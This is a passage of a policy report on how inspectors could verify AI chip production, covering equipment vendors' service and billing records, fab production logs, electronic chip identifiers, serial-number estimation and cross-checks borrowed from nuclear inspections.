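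Public information may become scarcer. Chen (2026), in *TSMC fast-tracks CoPoS*, reports that suppliers for TSMC's next packaging method are under a gag order. The method builds packages on panels instead of round wafers, which would also make past figures for packages per wafer useless. In late November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* still covered only the period to the end of 2025, although its *AI chips* page shows that the sales data had been updated that month.

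Epoch AI's estimates depend on companies that report revenue to investors, customers whose orders analysts can trace, and suppliers who talk to journalists. A secret program, such as one run in a state-owned packaging plant, would supply none of this evidence. Inspectors would have to ask for the underlying records of HBM stacks delivered, interposer wafers started, and packages that passed or failed the final test.

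Memory delivery records would be the hardest of these for a packaging plant to falsify alone, because the seller has its own copy. TSMC makes both the logic dies and most of the packages for leading accelerators, so it holds both sets of records, but it has to get the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from other companies. A country that made its own HBM could control the memory seller's records too.

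## What do equipment vendors know about a fab that the fab cannot rewrite?

Like memory makers, the companies that build a fab's machines keep their own records of a chipmaker's business. They also install and repair the machines and supply their parts, and each job leaves a file that the fab's staff cannot edit. These files are strong evidence of which machines a fab had and when it was using them, but weaker evidence of how many wafers it made, unless the vendor also measures use or charges for it.

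### What vendors keep on file

Five companies sell an estimated 80 to 85 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment, according to a 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. They are ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States. An inspector with access to their files could learn about most of the machines in a typical fab.

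ASML is in constant contact with its customers. It says it has around 10,000 customer support staff and meets more than 99 percent of requests for parts within 24 hours. Its staff use diagnostics to predict failures and monitoring software to find machines that produce less than they could. This monitoring requires some measure of how much each machine produces.

The table below lists what each kind of file could establish. The entries are inferences from the purpose of the files.

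| Vendor's file | What it could establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shipment and installation | Model, serial number, first location, earliest date of use | Whether the customer later moved the machine |
| Engineers' visit reports | That the machine was present and working on a certain day | Activity between visits |
| Spare parts sent and returned | Roughly how hard the machine worked | Parts held in stock or fitted to another machine |
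| Diagnostic data | Machine activity, perhaps down to single exposures | Which chips the wafers carried |
| Software licenses | Which functions the machine had, and when | How much the fab used them |
| Bills based on pulses | Pulses fired by the light source | How many wafers the pulses exposed |

Visit reports would be especially valuable if engineers recorded the machine's counters. Suppose an engineer recorded a laser's lifetime count as 200 billion pulses one January and 248 billion the next. If the fab later showed an inspector a counter reading 220 billion, the inspector would know that someone had altered it. The inspector could also calculate from the two old readings that the laser fired 48 billion pulses that year, about what Cymer's figures imply for a busy fab. Engineers have a practical reason to record the count because they use it to schedule maintenance.

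Vendors' parts files can partly make up for the loss of worn parts that fabs send back for recycling. The vendor may record which machine a laser chamber came from, how many pulses it fired and how worn it was. Records of parts sent out are less precise. ASML stores spare parts close to its customers, so a part may be delivered months before an engineer fits it.

Installation files can also go out of date. ASML offers to move machines for customers and would have a record of any move it made. But if a fab moved a scanner without ASML's help, the file would still list the old address until an engineer next visited.

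### Bills that count pulses

Some service contracts for lithography lasers produce an even better record. Cymer's annual reports from before ASML bought the company in 2013 describe a program called OnPulse, in which chipmakers paid for parts and service by the number of pulses their lasers fired. A vendor that charges this way needs a pulse count for every billing period, and it keeps the bills for its own accounts.

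A fab would like a low count because it would pay less, while the vendor would like a high one, so if both accept the same bills for years, neither is likely to have found a large error. The payments also appear in bank records and in both companies' audited accounts, so a fab that wanted to change the history would have to alter those as well as the file on the laser.

A fab hiding production would also want a low count. But the vendor already has a commercial reason to guard against undercounting, and it can compare the count with the wear on every chamber it replaces. One chamber that seemed to fail at half its normal life might be defective, but the vendor would notice if all of a fab's chambers seemed to fail that early.

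A bill for 48 billion pulses represents about 1.9 million wafer exposures, at the 25,600 pulses per exposure estimated earlier. If the machine printed only the twelve critical layers of 7-nanometer chips, with two to four exposures each, those exposures correspond to 39,000 to 78,000 wafers. Even an exact bill can't narrow this range, because it comes from the number of exposures assumed per layer.

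The usefulness of the bills also depends on the contract. A bill that lists each laser's serial number and pulse count is far more useful than a yearly dollar total for all of a company's fabs, since discounts and price changes would obscure the number of pulses. If the contract set a minimum fee, the amount billed would not track use below that minimum. Cymer's bills also cover only Cymer's lasers, so checking a fab that also used Gigaphoton's would require a second set of bills.

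### How machine data reaches the vendor

Diagnostic data could be the most detailed vendor record, but its value depends on how the vendor gets it. With a live connection, the vendor would receive a copy almost as soon as the machine created the data. The fab could cut the connection, but the vendor would see the gap. If engineers collect the data during visits, the fab has time to delete or edit files before they arrive, and it can refuse to let them take anything away.

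According to ASML's public description of its support service, its specialists gather information together with customers. This suggests that ASML gets at least some of its data only with the fab's cooperation. It is unclear from the description whether the machines also send data over a live connection, and practice may differ between customers. Chipmakers guard their process data closely, and one in a secret program would have even more reason to keep its machines offline.

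The clearest claim that vendors have data beyond a fab's reach comes from *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), written by a pseudonymous engineer who reports 30 years of work in lithography. It says that ASML's scanners generate machine data that even the fabs running them can't see. It describes this data as central to how ASML improves its machines, and argues that a Chinese toolmaker with access to it could learn to build its own scanners.

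This is one practitioner's account, in an essay that argues against cutting off service. If it is right, the data would be hard to falsify, because a fab's staff can't convincingly edit a log they can't read. They could still destroy the log or keep it from leaving the building. If the log were stored only inside the scanner, an inspector would also need ASML to agree to decode it. The most useful log for an inspector would be one that the fab can't read and that ASML has already copied.

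In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could remotely disable TSMC's EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. This ability doesn't prove that ASML receives production data from the machines, because a connection that carries a shutdown command may carry little data back. A vendor could also disable a machine without any live connection, for example by refusing to renew a software license that expires every few months. And the report was about EUV machines in Taiwan, so it is little evidence of ASML's access to DUV machines in China.

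### The EUV machine suspected of being in China

A June 2026 dispute about what China's fabs could make centered on vendor records. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML executives that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China, according to *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026). Exports of these machines to China have never been allowed. ASML replied that it had never shipped one there, nor any component specially designed for one.

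ASML also argued that it would be close to impossible for anyone to move one of its EUV machines without its knowledge, let alone run it. The machines are about the size of a school bus, weigh about 180 tonnes and need constant servicing, and ASML builds them in small numbers. Liu (2026), in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*, reports that some industry observers agreed and met Lutnick's concern with skepticism and even ridicule, since the machines travel in huge cargo planes and require extensive installation and calibration.

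The argument about moving a machine is one that an auditor could test. ASML is the only company that makes commercial EUV scanners, so

machines built = machines at known sites + machines in transit or under repair + machines scrapped

An auditor could check each serial number against a recent service visit and send someone to look at any machine that ASML had not serviced for months. If every number matched, it would be very unlikely that there was a complete ASML machine in China. For older machines, the auditor would also have to verify that those recorded as "scrapped" had been destroyed, because their parts might otherwise have been resold.

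The argument about running a machine is weaker, because a missing service record shows that ASML didn't maintain a machine in China, but someone else might have. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) argues that having a machine does not give its owner the maintenance skills needed to run it at competitive performance and scale. But a secret program might accept much worse performance.

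Even a poorly maintained EUV scanner could make enough chips to matter. At 160 wafers an hour, a scanner that never stopped would make about 1.4 million exposures a year, enough for 70,000 wafers with 20 EUV layers each. If it worked only a tenth of the time, it could still serve 7,000 wafers. At the yields assumed earlier for Huawei's accelerators, that would be enough to make roughly 60,000 accelerators, provided that the fab could carry out all the other steps of such an advanced process. That is within the range of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s that Koopmanschap and Barten thought inspectors could miss.

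ASML's files could not rule out an EUV machine built by someone else. Gilli and colleagues cite media reports from December 2025 that former ASML engineers had helped a Chinese laboratory produce an EUV prototype, partly by studying older machines and their components. A count of complete machines also would not settle whether ASML had exported EUV-related equipment, as unnamed US officials claim and ASML denies.

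Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. The Commerce Department did not answer when Bloomberg asked whether it had proof, and anonymous officials declined to provide any because the information was sensitive. According to Gilli and colleagues, no supporting evidence had become public by late July. In November, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) still stated without qualification that ASML had never shipped an EUV machine to China.

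ASML had the best records for answering the accusation, but it was also the company being accused. If it had found that a machine was missing, it would have had strong reasons to keep quiet. An inspector would want to see the underlying files and compare them with the records of ASML's customers and air carriers.

### What sales records have already revealed

When vendors share some of their sales records, outsiders can learn how much a country's buyers spend with them. All five toolmakers gave the House Select Committee sales information for their 2022 to 2024 fiscal years and part of 2025. The committee reported that Chinese buyers spent $38 billion on the companies' products and services in 2024, or 39 percent of the companies' worldwide revenue.

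The unit sales are more useful for estimating capacity. The table below gives the share of ASML's lithography machines, by number, that went to China.

| Type of machine | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV immersion (most advanced DUV) | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry lithography | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography | 29% | 44% | 59% |

China accounted for only 36 percent of ASML's revenue in 2024, because ASML sells its expensive EUV machines elsewhere. An analyst who split ASML's total unit sales among countries by revenue would have missed well over a third of the machines that went to China.

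Records for individual models show how buyers responded to export controls. After the Dutch government restricted three advanced immersion scanners in late 2023, Chinese orders for two of them, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, fell to zero. Orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. The buyers said these machines were for fabs making less advanced chips, but they can also make 7-nanometer chips. Sales files identify the customer and the model, but the customer may use the machine for something other than its stated purpose or pass it to another fab.

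Lam Research's sales show that a vendor's customers can change while its equipment sales continue. In 2023, 29 percent of its Chinese revenue came from companies that were on a US restricted list at the time of sale. In 2024, that share fell to 7 percent. Over the same period, the share from all companies listed by February 2025, including those added after the sale, rose from 39 to 59 percent. The Select Committee suggests that Lam may have redirected sales to substitutes for the restricted companies, though it does not allege that any sale was illegal. An inspector who asked only about a few known AI chip fabs could have missed the substitutes.

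A count of machines is a poor guide to output. At 275 wafers an hour, one immersion scanner could make at most 2.4 million exposures a year, enough for 50,000 to 100,000 wafers of 7-nanometer chips if it printed only the critical layers. @lithos_graphein estimates that 350 of ASML's advanced scanners are in operation in China, which would put the upper limit at about 18 to 35 million wafers a year, more than TSMC's entire 2024 capacity of a little over 16 million. China's real output of advanced chips is far below this limit, because most of the scanners do other work and a fab needs many other machines.

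The ceiling is more useful for a single site. A fab with only two immersion scanners in ASML's files could not have made 300,000 7-nanometer wafers in a year unless it had obtained other scanners elsewhere. The same files would expose a much bigger deception if they listed scanners at a site the government had not declared.

An important weakness of the report's figures as evidence is that the Select Committee assumed the companies' information was accurate and let each company comment on the findings about it. That is normal for a congressional investigation of cooperative companies, but an arms control inspector would also want to see shipping papers, customs declarations and a sample of the machines.

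### What a service ban would do to the evidence

Vendors can add to their records of a machine only while they are allowed to service it. US export controls already prohibit Americans without a license from supporting advanced chip production by restricted Chinese companies, so American toolmakers' files on those fabs may contain little about recent years. In 2024, the Dutch government also reportedly planned not to renew ASML's licenses to maintain its best DUV machines in China (van Gerven, 2024, *ASML faces more restrictions in China as Dutch government gives in*).

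The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware), which members of both parties introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would go further. It would give the Netherlands, Japan and other equipment-making countries 150 days to match American restrictions on chipmaking tools for China. If they refused, the US would apply its own controls to their companies' machines. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), the bill as of October would stop ASML from providing maintenance, software updates or spare parts for its machines in China.

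Congress was close to a decision in early December. Lawmakers had moved in July to put the MATCH Act and two other export control bills into the annual defense bill, and Beijing protested (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On December 3 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, endorsed the plan (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that negotiators had softened the service ban, so that companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China. Faisal gives no source for this change, so it remains uncertain until Congress publishes the text.

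Supporters of the bill argue that Chinese fabs depend heavily on foreign machines. IO+ quotes the advocacy group FDD Action, which calls DUV lithography "the single most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain." Chiu (2026), in *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions*, adds that China's own immersion scanners are not yet ready for production, and that continued foreign servicing helps their development. The Select Committee objects that American toolmakers face tighter limits than their Dutch and Japanese competitors, and wants allied governments to restrict service contracts too.

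Opponents expect a ban to speed up the copying it is meant to prevent. @lithos_graphein argues that it would leave Chinese engineers free to take apart a fleet worth more than $25 billion, along with the hidden machine data. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has said limiting sales would push Chinese rivals to develop their own tools faster. Chiu and @lithos_graphein disagree about whether Chinese engineers learn more from working alongside a vendor or from machines the vendor has abandoned. Nobody has tested either claim on a fleet of this size.

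European governments also object to the bill's reach. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reported that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of trade ministers on November 30. Days later, The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reported that the prime minister would appeal to Congress directly.

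This debate is about chip output and copying, but a complete ban would also damage the evidence of past production. Vendors' files would still cover the years before the ban, and a last round of visits could record the final counter readings. After that, a fab could reset its counters, and the vendor would have no later readings to contradict them. If @lithos_graphein is right about the hidden data, the fab would also have years to learn to read and then edit it.

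A permission system would do less harm and might create a new record, because vendors would have to tell the US government what they wanted to service. Existing license files suggest that such records can lack detail. One toolmaker submitted 196 applications between 2021 and 2024 to export items to SMIC or its restricted affiliates. The government approved 110, denied 22, returned 32 without a decision and had not decided the other 32. The data the Select Committee received did not specify which items the approved licenses covered, and an approval doesn't prove that the vendor delivered anything.

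### How independent is a vendor?

A vendor's files are outside the fab's control, but the vendor depends on the fab for business. China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to Stanciuc, and ASML expects about a fifth in 2026. A vendor that gave inspectors production data without its customers' consent would risk losing those customers. Chinese law may also deter vendors from sharing data. IO+ reports that China adopted decrees in 2026 that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. The decrees might not apply to an agreement that China had signed, but an inspector acting without China's consent would probably get little help from ASML's staff there.

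The Chinese government may also be able to alter some of the records. ASML has a repair center in Beijing, and its engineers in China are subject to Chinese law. If visit reports exist only on a server there, officials could order changes to them. Copies at ASML's headquarters would be much safer, especially if the local office had sent them at the time of each visit.

Conversely, Chinese officials might reasonably suspect that a Dutch or American vendor would exaggerate a Chinese fab's output if Washington asked. The Netherlands decides whether ASML may export, and the United States has repeatedly pressed the Dutch government to refuse. Under an agreement with the United States, China would also want to verify production at fabs in the United States and Taiwan, and it would have to rely on many of the same vendors. Bills and visit reports from before the agreement would be more convincing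 to both sides than summaries a vendor prepared afterward, because each customer should have its own copy to compare.

Foreign vendors' files will also cover less of China's production as its fabs buy more domestic equipment. Chinese toolmakers had 14 percent of their home market in 2023, up from 6 percent in 2020, although the Select Committee reported in 2025 that none had yet produced a commercially viable DUV lithography machine. Some of these toolmakers are hardly independent of their customers. A Shenzhen government investment company owns the toolmaker SiCarrier and three chipmakers, SwaySure, PST and PXW, that the Select Committee links to Huawei. If one of those chipmakers used SiCarrier's machines, the same owner could tell both companies what to put in their files.

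## What do a fab's own production logs and chip identifiers preserve?

Unlike equipment vendors' files, which cover a fab's machines, the fab's own production logs track its wafers. A complete set would give an inspector most of the information missing from the earlier estimates, including how many wafers the fab started, which product each one carried and how many good dies came out. But the fab controls the logs and can edit them. The identifiers inside its chips are much harder to change, and they leave the fab with the chips. Each identifier describes only one die, however.

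### What the logs record about each wafer

A manufacturing execution system (MES) is software that sends each wafer to its next machine and records what happens there. Wafers travel in lots, usually of 25. According to *Semiconductor Fabs III*, an essay by a fab engineer, each new lot gets a lot number and a device name, and the system then has a list of every process the lot must go through. Docsie's *Wafer Process Traveler* (2026), a generic template for tracking a lot, also has fields for the number of wafers, the process generation, the start date and the owner. These fields would be enough for an inspector to add up the wafers started for each product.

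At each step the system records which machine was used, the start and stop times, anything unusual and any measurements. The machines themselves produce far more data. PDF Solutions, which sells software for analyzing such data, says in *Semiconductor Manufacturing Data 101* that a modern machine may have 100 to 200 sensors.

Adding up lots can give the wrong count because engineers often split a lot to try different settings on a few wafers, then merge it again, so one lot may appear under several numbers. Siemens' *Why traceability matters* (2026) warns that a split can break the record altogether, though Siemens has a commercial interest in the problem. Counting individual wafers, which the system normally tracks separately, is safer. The units can also change. In Critical Manufacturing's *General Semiconductor Model*, a guide to that company's MES, a lot's main quantity switches from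 wafers to dies between testing and packaging. An inspector who missed the switch could mistake 25 wafers with 61 dies each for 1,525 wafers.

SEMI, the trade association, publishes standards for much of this data, which would help an inspector compare fabs that use different software.

| Standard | What it covers | Use to an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| SEMI E10 | Six states that a machine can be in, such as productive, standby or unscheduled downtime | Hours of production on each machine |
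| SEMI E116 | Whether a machine is idle, busy or blocked | A more direct record of machine activity |
| SEMI E90 | Tracking of individual wafers | Which wafers a machine processed |
| SEMI E142 | Maps of wafers and packaging materials | Test result and position of each die |

Machine states set an upper limit on output. If a scanner rated at 275 wafers an hour logged 6,000 productive hours in a year, it made at most 1.65 million exposures. Some of those hours may have gone to test wafers. E10 has a separate state for engineering work, but Critical Manufacturing's *E116 Process State Model* converts every "busy" period to "productive", so a fab that relied only on this conversion would log its experiments as production.

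An E142 wafer map stores each die's grade or type of failure as a bin code. According to Critical Manufacturing, the map can also include layers for device identifiers, measurements and transfers. The transfer layer is especially useful because it can connect a wafer to finished accelerators by showing where each die went during packaging.

However, test equipment may number the positions on a wafer differently from the standard (Sun, 2026, *Major Revision Underway for SEMI E142*). An inspector tracing an individual die could therefore match it to its neighbor's test result, though the total number of good dies would be the same either way. SEMI planned to vote in August and September 2026 on a standard way to convert between the two numbering systems.

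### How long fabs keep the logs

PDF Solutions puts retention requirements at 5 to 15 years, depending on the customer and the application. The longer periods may not apply to AI chips, because Semiconductor Engineering's *Too Much Fab And Test Data, Low Utilization* attributes archives of 10 to 15 years to contracts with military and automotive customers. A fab that kept its AI chip records for only five years could already have deleted those from 2020.

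Sensor readings disappear from everyday use much sooner. yieldWerx, another software vendor, says engineers keep the raw data in fast storage for three months and summaries for longer. The period is short because of the volume of data, which the engineer's essay estimates at about 1,000 terabytes of raw signals a year for a fab with 1,000 machines.

A production history needs only a tiny part of this. A fab that started 50,000 wafers a month would start 6 million in ten years. With a kilobyte for each wafer and 100 bytes for each of its 61 dies, the whole history would take up about 43 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Storing it would cost almost nothing, so cost is a poor reason to delete it, and an agreement could require fabs to keep it.

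### The identifier inside the chip

An electronic chip identifier (ECID) is usually stored in a row of microscopic fuses on the die. Each fuse starts as a zero, and a burst of current can "blow" it to make it a one. Manufacturers typically write the ECID during wafer testing, before packaging the die.

Texas Instruments' *Die-ID Registers* shows how one of the company's chips stores its lot, wafer and position on the wafer in a 64-bit number. Six bits hold the wafer number, which can go up to 63. An inspector with the fab's logs could use such a number to locate the chip on a wafer map.

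Nvidia's *fuse tegra30*, driver software for its Tegra processors, has fields for the same information and for the fab. Nvidia's newer vehicle chips use a 512-bit ECID. The company's *NvSys Structure Changes* names the function that reads this ECID, and the name suggests that the function returns a scrambled version. A scrambled identifier can still be unique, but an inspector would need the manufacturer's records to trace it to a wafer. These documents don't cover Nvidia's data center accelerators, though those probably have identifiers too. According to SC Media, ECIDs are far from universal but well established in complex chips such as processors.

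An inspector can read an ECID without opening the package, through the test port defined in the IEEE 1149.1-2013 standard. The port, commonly known as JTAG, has four or five pins that the inspector can reach on the circuit board. IEEE-USA InSight put the price of a reader at under $250 when the standard came out. Software can sometimes read the number too, but on Nvidia's vehicle chips this depends on a setting in the system's configuration, according to *System ECID Information*. An agreement would have to guarantee inspectors access.

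Sources disagree about how secure ECIDs are. IEEE-USA InSight quotes the standard's chair saying they virtually eliminate counterfeiting that relies on re-marking a package, while *Towards the Avoidance of Counterfeit Memory* (2019) calls ECID schemes susceptible to tampering. Their security depends on who tampers with them and what that person wants to change.

A later owner can blow more fuses to turn zeros into ones, but can't turn ones into zeros. Suppose a die came from wafer 5, which is 000101 in binary. Blowing one more fuse could change it to 7 (000111) or 13 (001101), but nothing could change it to 4 (000100). Microwave Journal's *Supply Chain Security and Counterfeit Detection Using Universal Chip Telemetry* notes that such a change might produce another legitimate-looking number. An owner could also erase the identity by blowing every fuse, but an inspector would notice.

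Restoring a blown fuse would require opening the package and rebuilding the circuit on each die with a focused ion beam, which is impractical for thousands of accelerators.

The fab faces no such obstacle, because it starts with blank fuses. It could leave an undeclared die's fuses blank, invent a number for the die or copy the number of a declared chip. An ECID therefore protects much better against smugglers and dishonest owners than against a dishonest manufacturer.

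### Cankaya's proposal for a public fingerprint

Naci Cankaya argues in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that TSMC almost certainly has a list of the identifiers of every AI chip it has made, and should protect it now because an insider could alter it to help smugglers or a secret data center. Cankaya infers this list's existence from normal industry practice, not from any statement by TSMC. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, over the alleged theft of process secrets. Investigators found that they had photographed more than 1,000 confidential images from company screens.

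Under the proposal, TSMC would publish a short number calculated from the whole list, without revealing the list. This number is the root of a Merkle tree, which combines the fingerprints of the entries in pairs until only one remains.

In a toy version with four chips, each chip's fingerprint is the last three digits of 789 times its number. Combining two fingerprints gives the last three digits of 3 times the left one plus 7 times the right one. Suppose an employee later replaces chip 103 with an invented chip 903.

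| Step | Original list | Edited list |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 101, 102, 103, 104 | 101, 102, 903, 104 |
| Fingerprint of each chip | 689, 478, 267, 056 | 689, 478, 467, 056 |
| Fingerprint of each pair | 413, 193 | 413, 793 |
| Root | 590 | 790 |

If TSMC had already published 590, anyone who recalculated the root from the edited list would discover the change. In this toy version, a forger could easily find edits that cancel each other out. A real system would use a function such as SHA-256, which *ICtoken* (2024) proposes for chip identifiers. There is no publicly known practical way to find such edits with SHA-256.

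The tree also lets TSMC prove that one chip is on the list without revealing the rest. For chip 103, TSMC would disclose only the fingerprints 056 and 413. An inspector could calculate 267 from the chip's own number, combine it with 056 to get 193, and combine 413 with 193 to get 590. For a list of a million chips, the proof needs only about 20 fingerprints.

An outsider could guess entries on the secret list and check them against disclosed fingerprints. An ordinary ECID consists of a lot, a wafer and a position, so someone who knew the lot number would have only 25 wafers × 61 positions = 1,525 possible dies to try. TSMC could prevent this by adding a secret random number to each entry before calculating its fingerprint.

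Cankaya proposes that TSMC publish a new root whenever it adds a batch of chips, without disclosing the batch's size. Early publication matters because a root published in 2027 for chips made in 2023 can expose only edits made after 2027. Cankaya adds that a fingerprint is more credible if it predates any dispute about what TSMC made.

However, a root cannot prove that the original list was complete. If the fab in the example had also made chip 105 but never entered it, the root would still be 590 and every check would succeed.

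Cankaya considers this possibility contrived. Someone would have had to plan secret chips before governments had much reason to want them, and pressure TSMC into making them without any outsider or whistleblower noticing. This argument is reasonable for TSMC's older chips, but much weaker for chips made after negotiations begin or at a state-owned fab whose government wants a secret program.

The list would also show which chips exist but not where they went. *Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance* (2024) proposes recording each transfer of a chip between companies in a shared ledger. That would help trace declared chips, but not chips that were never entered in the ledger.

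### Estimating a total from serial numbers

Inspectors can test whether a list is complete by checking it against chips found elsewhere, such as in a data center, a smuggler's shipment or the second-hand market. If the manufacturer assigned serial numbers consecutively, inspectors can estimate the total from even a few chips.

Allied analysts used this method in the Second World War. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) describes how a group at the American embassy in London started with the markings on about 2,000 German tires and later studied tanks. The group estimated that Germany made 327 tanks in August 1942. The conventional intelligence estimate was 1,550, and German records later showed 342.

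The standard formula is

N ≈ m(1 + 1/k) − 1

where N is the total number made, m is the highest serial number found and k is the number of items in the sample. Simon (2023), in *A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem*, explains the reasoning. The total must be at least m, and the average gap between the numbers in the sample is a sensible guess for how far it extends beyond m.

Suppose a fab declares 100,000 accelerators, and inspectors find 20 whose highest serial number is 114,000. Then

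N ≈ 114,000 × (1 + 1/20) − 1 = 119,699

The number 114,000 alone contradicts the declaration, and the formula estimates how many accelerators the declaration omits. With 20 chips, the standard error is about 5 percent, similar to that of the graphite test at Trawsfynydd. The method is also quite likely to expose the false declaration. If the fab had made 120,000 accelerators, there is only about a 3 percent chance that all 20 chips would be numbered 100,000 or lower.

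If the first serial number is unknown, Clark, Gonye and Miller (2021), in *Lessons from the German Tank Problem*, derive a version that uses the spread s between the lowest and highest numbers:

N ≈ s(1 + 2/(k − 1)) − 1

Both formulas assume that the manufacturer numbered its products consecutively and that every item was equally likely to end up in the sample. Chips may well not be numbered consecutively. An ordinary ECID records a chip's location rather than a running count, and a scrambled one has no useful order. Lot numbers might be consecutive. If the highest lot number among 20 chips were 4,000, the formula would give 4,199 lots, or up to about 105,000 wafers. But if the fab numbered all its products in one series, this would be its total output, not its output of AI chips.

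The second condition is hard to meet when the other side is hiding something. The wartime analysts had trouble with both conditions, and much the same problems arise with chips.

| Wartime problem | Effect | Equivalent for chips |
|---|---|---|
| Tank makers left parts of their number blocks unused | Estimates too high unless corrected | Lots with fewer than 25 wafers |
| Many tires came from aircraft shot down over Britain | Aircraft tires were 60% of the sample but 15% of output | Chips seized from smugglers |
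| Field staff neglected assault guns | 1942 estimate 71% too low | Chips in places inspectors can't enter |
| Experimental V-2 rockets had a separate number series | Estimate of at least 670, against 1,900 made | A separate series for secret chips |
| Factories made parts for V-1 flying bombs faster than they could assemble them | Estimate of 18,000 in two months, against 6,000 at most | Dies waiting for memory |

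The analysts corrected for unused tank numbers by looking at the last two digits. Low endings were more common than high ones, which indicated how full the blocks were. Inspectors could do the same with wafer numbers. If few of the recovered chips came from wafers 16 to 25, many lots were probably incomplete.

They also learned to use several series of serial numbers at once. Gearboxes were numbered without gaps, so one or two new tanks could be enough to update an estimate. An accelerator contains logic dies and memory stacks that may each have their own markings, so a small sample could likewise support several estimates.

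No correction could recover a separate series of serial numbers if none of them appeared in the sample. A government that kept its secret accelerators in one guarded building could stop inspectors from ever seeing their serial numbers.

### Looking for chips missing from the register

A simpler check works even if the identifiers have no order. Inspectors read the ECID of each chip they find and look it up in the manufacturer's register. A single genuine chip missing from the register shows that the register is incomplete, unless someone has altered the chip's fuses.

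If a share u of all chips is missing from the register, the chance that a random sample of k chips includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − u)^k

For a 95 percent chance, inspectors would need 29 chips if a tenth were unregistered, and about 300 if one in a hundred were.

The sample can also give a rough estimate of how many chips are missing from the register. Suppose the register lists 1 million chips, and 4 of 200 recovered chips are not on it. If 2 percent of all chips are unregistered, that is about 20,000 chips. Because the sample includes only four unregistered chips, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 5,000 to 53,000.

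This check would miss an undeclared chip with a copied identifier unless inspectors also looked for duplicates. It needs a sample that includes the hidden chips. Three hundred registered chips from commercial data centers would be good evidence about the commercial market, but almost no evidence about a military site that inspectors had never entered.

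## How could falsified or edited records be caught by comparing sources?

Someone could falsify almost any of the records described so far. But many of them describe the same wafers, so a forger who changes one may have to change others too, or comparing them could expose the change. Nuclear inspectors used this kind of comparison on physical samples from North Korea, and researchers have tried it on the operating records of a Norwegian reactor.

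### Plutonium and waste that didn't match

North Korea declared in 1992 that it had separated plutonium only once, but samples of the plutonium and the waste showed different shares of plutonium-240. This isotope builds up as fuel stays in a reactor, so plutonium and waste from the same fuel should contain the same share of it. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) adds that the plutonium didn't fit the history North Korea had declared for the fuel.

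In a statement to the UN Security Council, IAEA (1993) compared the plutonium and the waste to "two gloves which don't match". Each implied that there was an undeclared amount of the other. The agency told the Council that its analysis could not show whether the missing plutonium was in grams or kilograms, although according to a later review, the agency concluded that it was in kilograms.

The mismatch also led inspectors to look for waste. Each kilogram of separated plutonium leaves about 200 cubic meters of it, which is much harder to hide than the metal. Satellite images showed one building with a concealed lower floor and another site that workers had covered with earth and planted with trees. North Korea refused to let inspectors take samples at either, calling them military sites, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Nearly three decades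 later, IAEA (2022) reported that the agency still could not verify North Korea's declaration.

*Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security* describes how inspectors, with South Africa's cooperation, used thousands of pages of records to calculate how much highly enriched uranium the country should have. The calculation had an uncertainty of 526 kilograms of uranium-235, at two standard deviations, and the measured stock differed from the calculated amount by less than a fifth of that uncertainty. The IAEA judged the declaration consistent in 1993, but it could not rule out undeclared uranium until it had measured the enrichment waste more accurately, which took several years.

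Records kept honestly can also disagree, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove cheating. According to the same review, the United States had 2.4 metric tons less plutonium in 2009 than its records implied, and nobody knows whether the missing material ever existed.

Methods for interpreting waste have improved since 1992. *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste* (2024) develops a statistical method that uses several isotope ratios to infer how long the fuel was in the reactor and when it came out. In a simulated case in the earlier review, a state declares one civilian campaign and hides another that made weapons-grade plutonium. The mixed waste contains enough information to recover the date and fuel exposure of both campaigns.

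### One week of a reactor's history, from its files

Reistad and colleagues studied whether records alone could establish what a reactor had done. They chose JEEP II, a 2-megawatt research reactor in Norway that ran from 1966 to 2018. Its operators kept handwritten logbooks throughout. Instruments also drew charts on paper rolls and, from the early 2000s, saved data to memory cards. A staff member with long experience running the reactor helped interpret the entries.

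The researchers compared two independent measurements of the reactor's power from a week in early 2010. Temperature sensors measured how much the heavy water warmed as it crossed the core (6.15 degrees Celsius at full power), and a paper chart recorded the result. Radiation detectors around the reactor tank responded to the rate of fission, and their readings went into a digital file. The records showed six shutdowns on February 6. The reactor produced 67.1 percent of its maximum possible energy that day and 66.9 percent, or 9.36 megawatt-days, over the week.

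To hide an extra day of operation, a forger would have to change the chart, the digital file and the logbook so that they agreed hour by hour. Laboratories could look for ink not on sale at the claimed date, or for dents that handwriting left in the sheets below. The researchers published a cryptographic fingerprint of the digital file, which would expose any edit made after they copied it in 2021.

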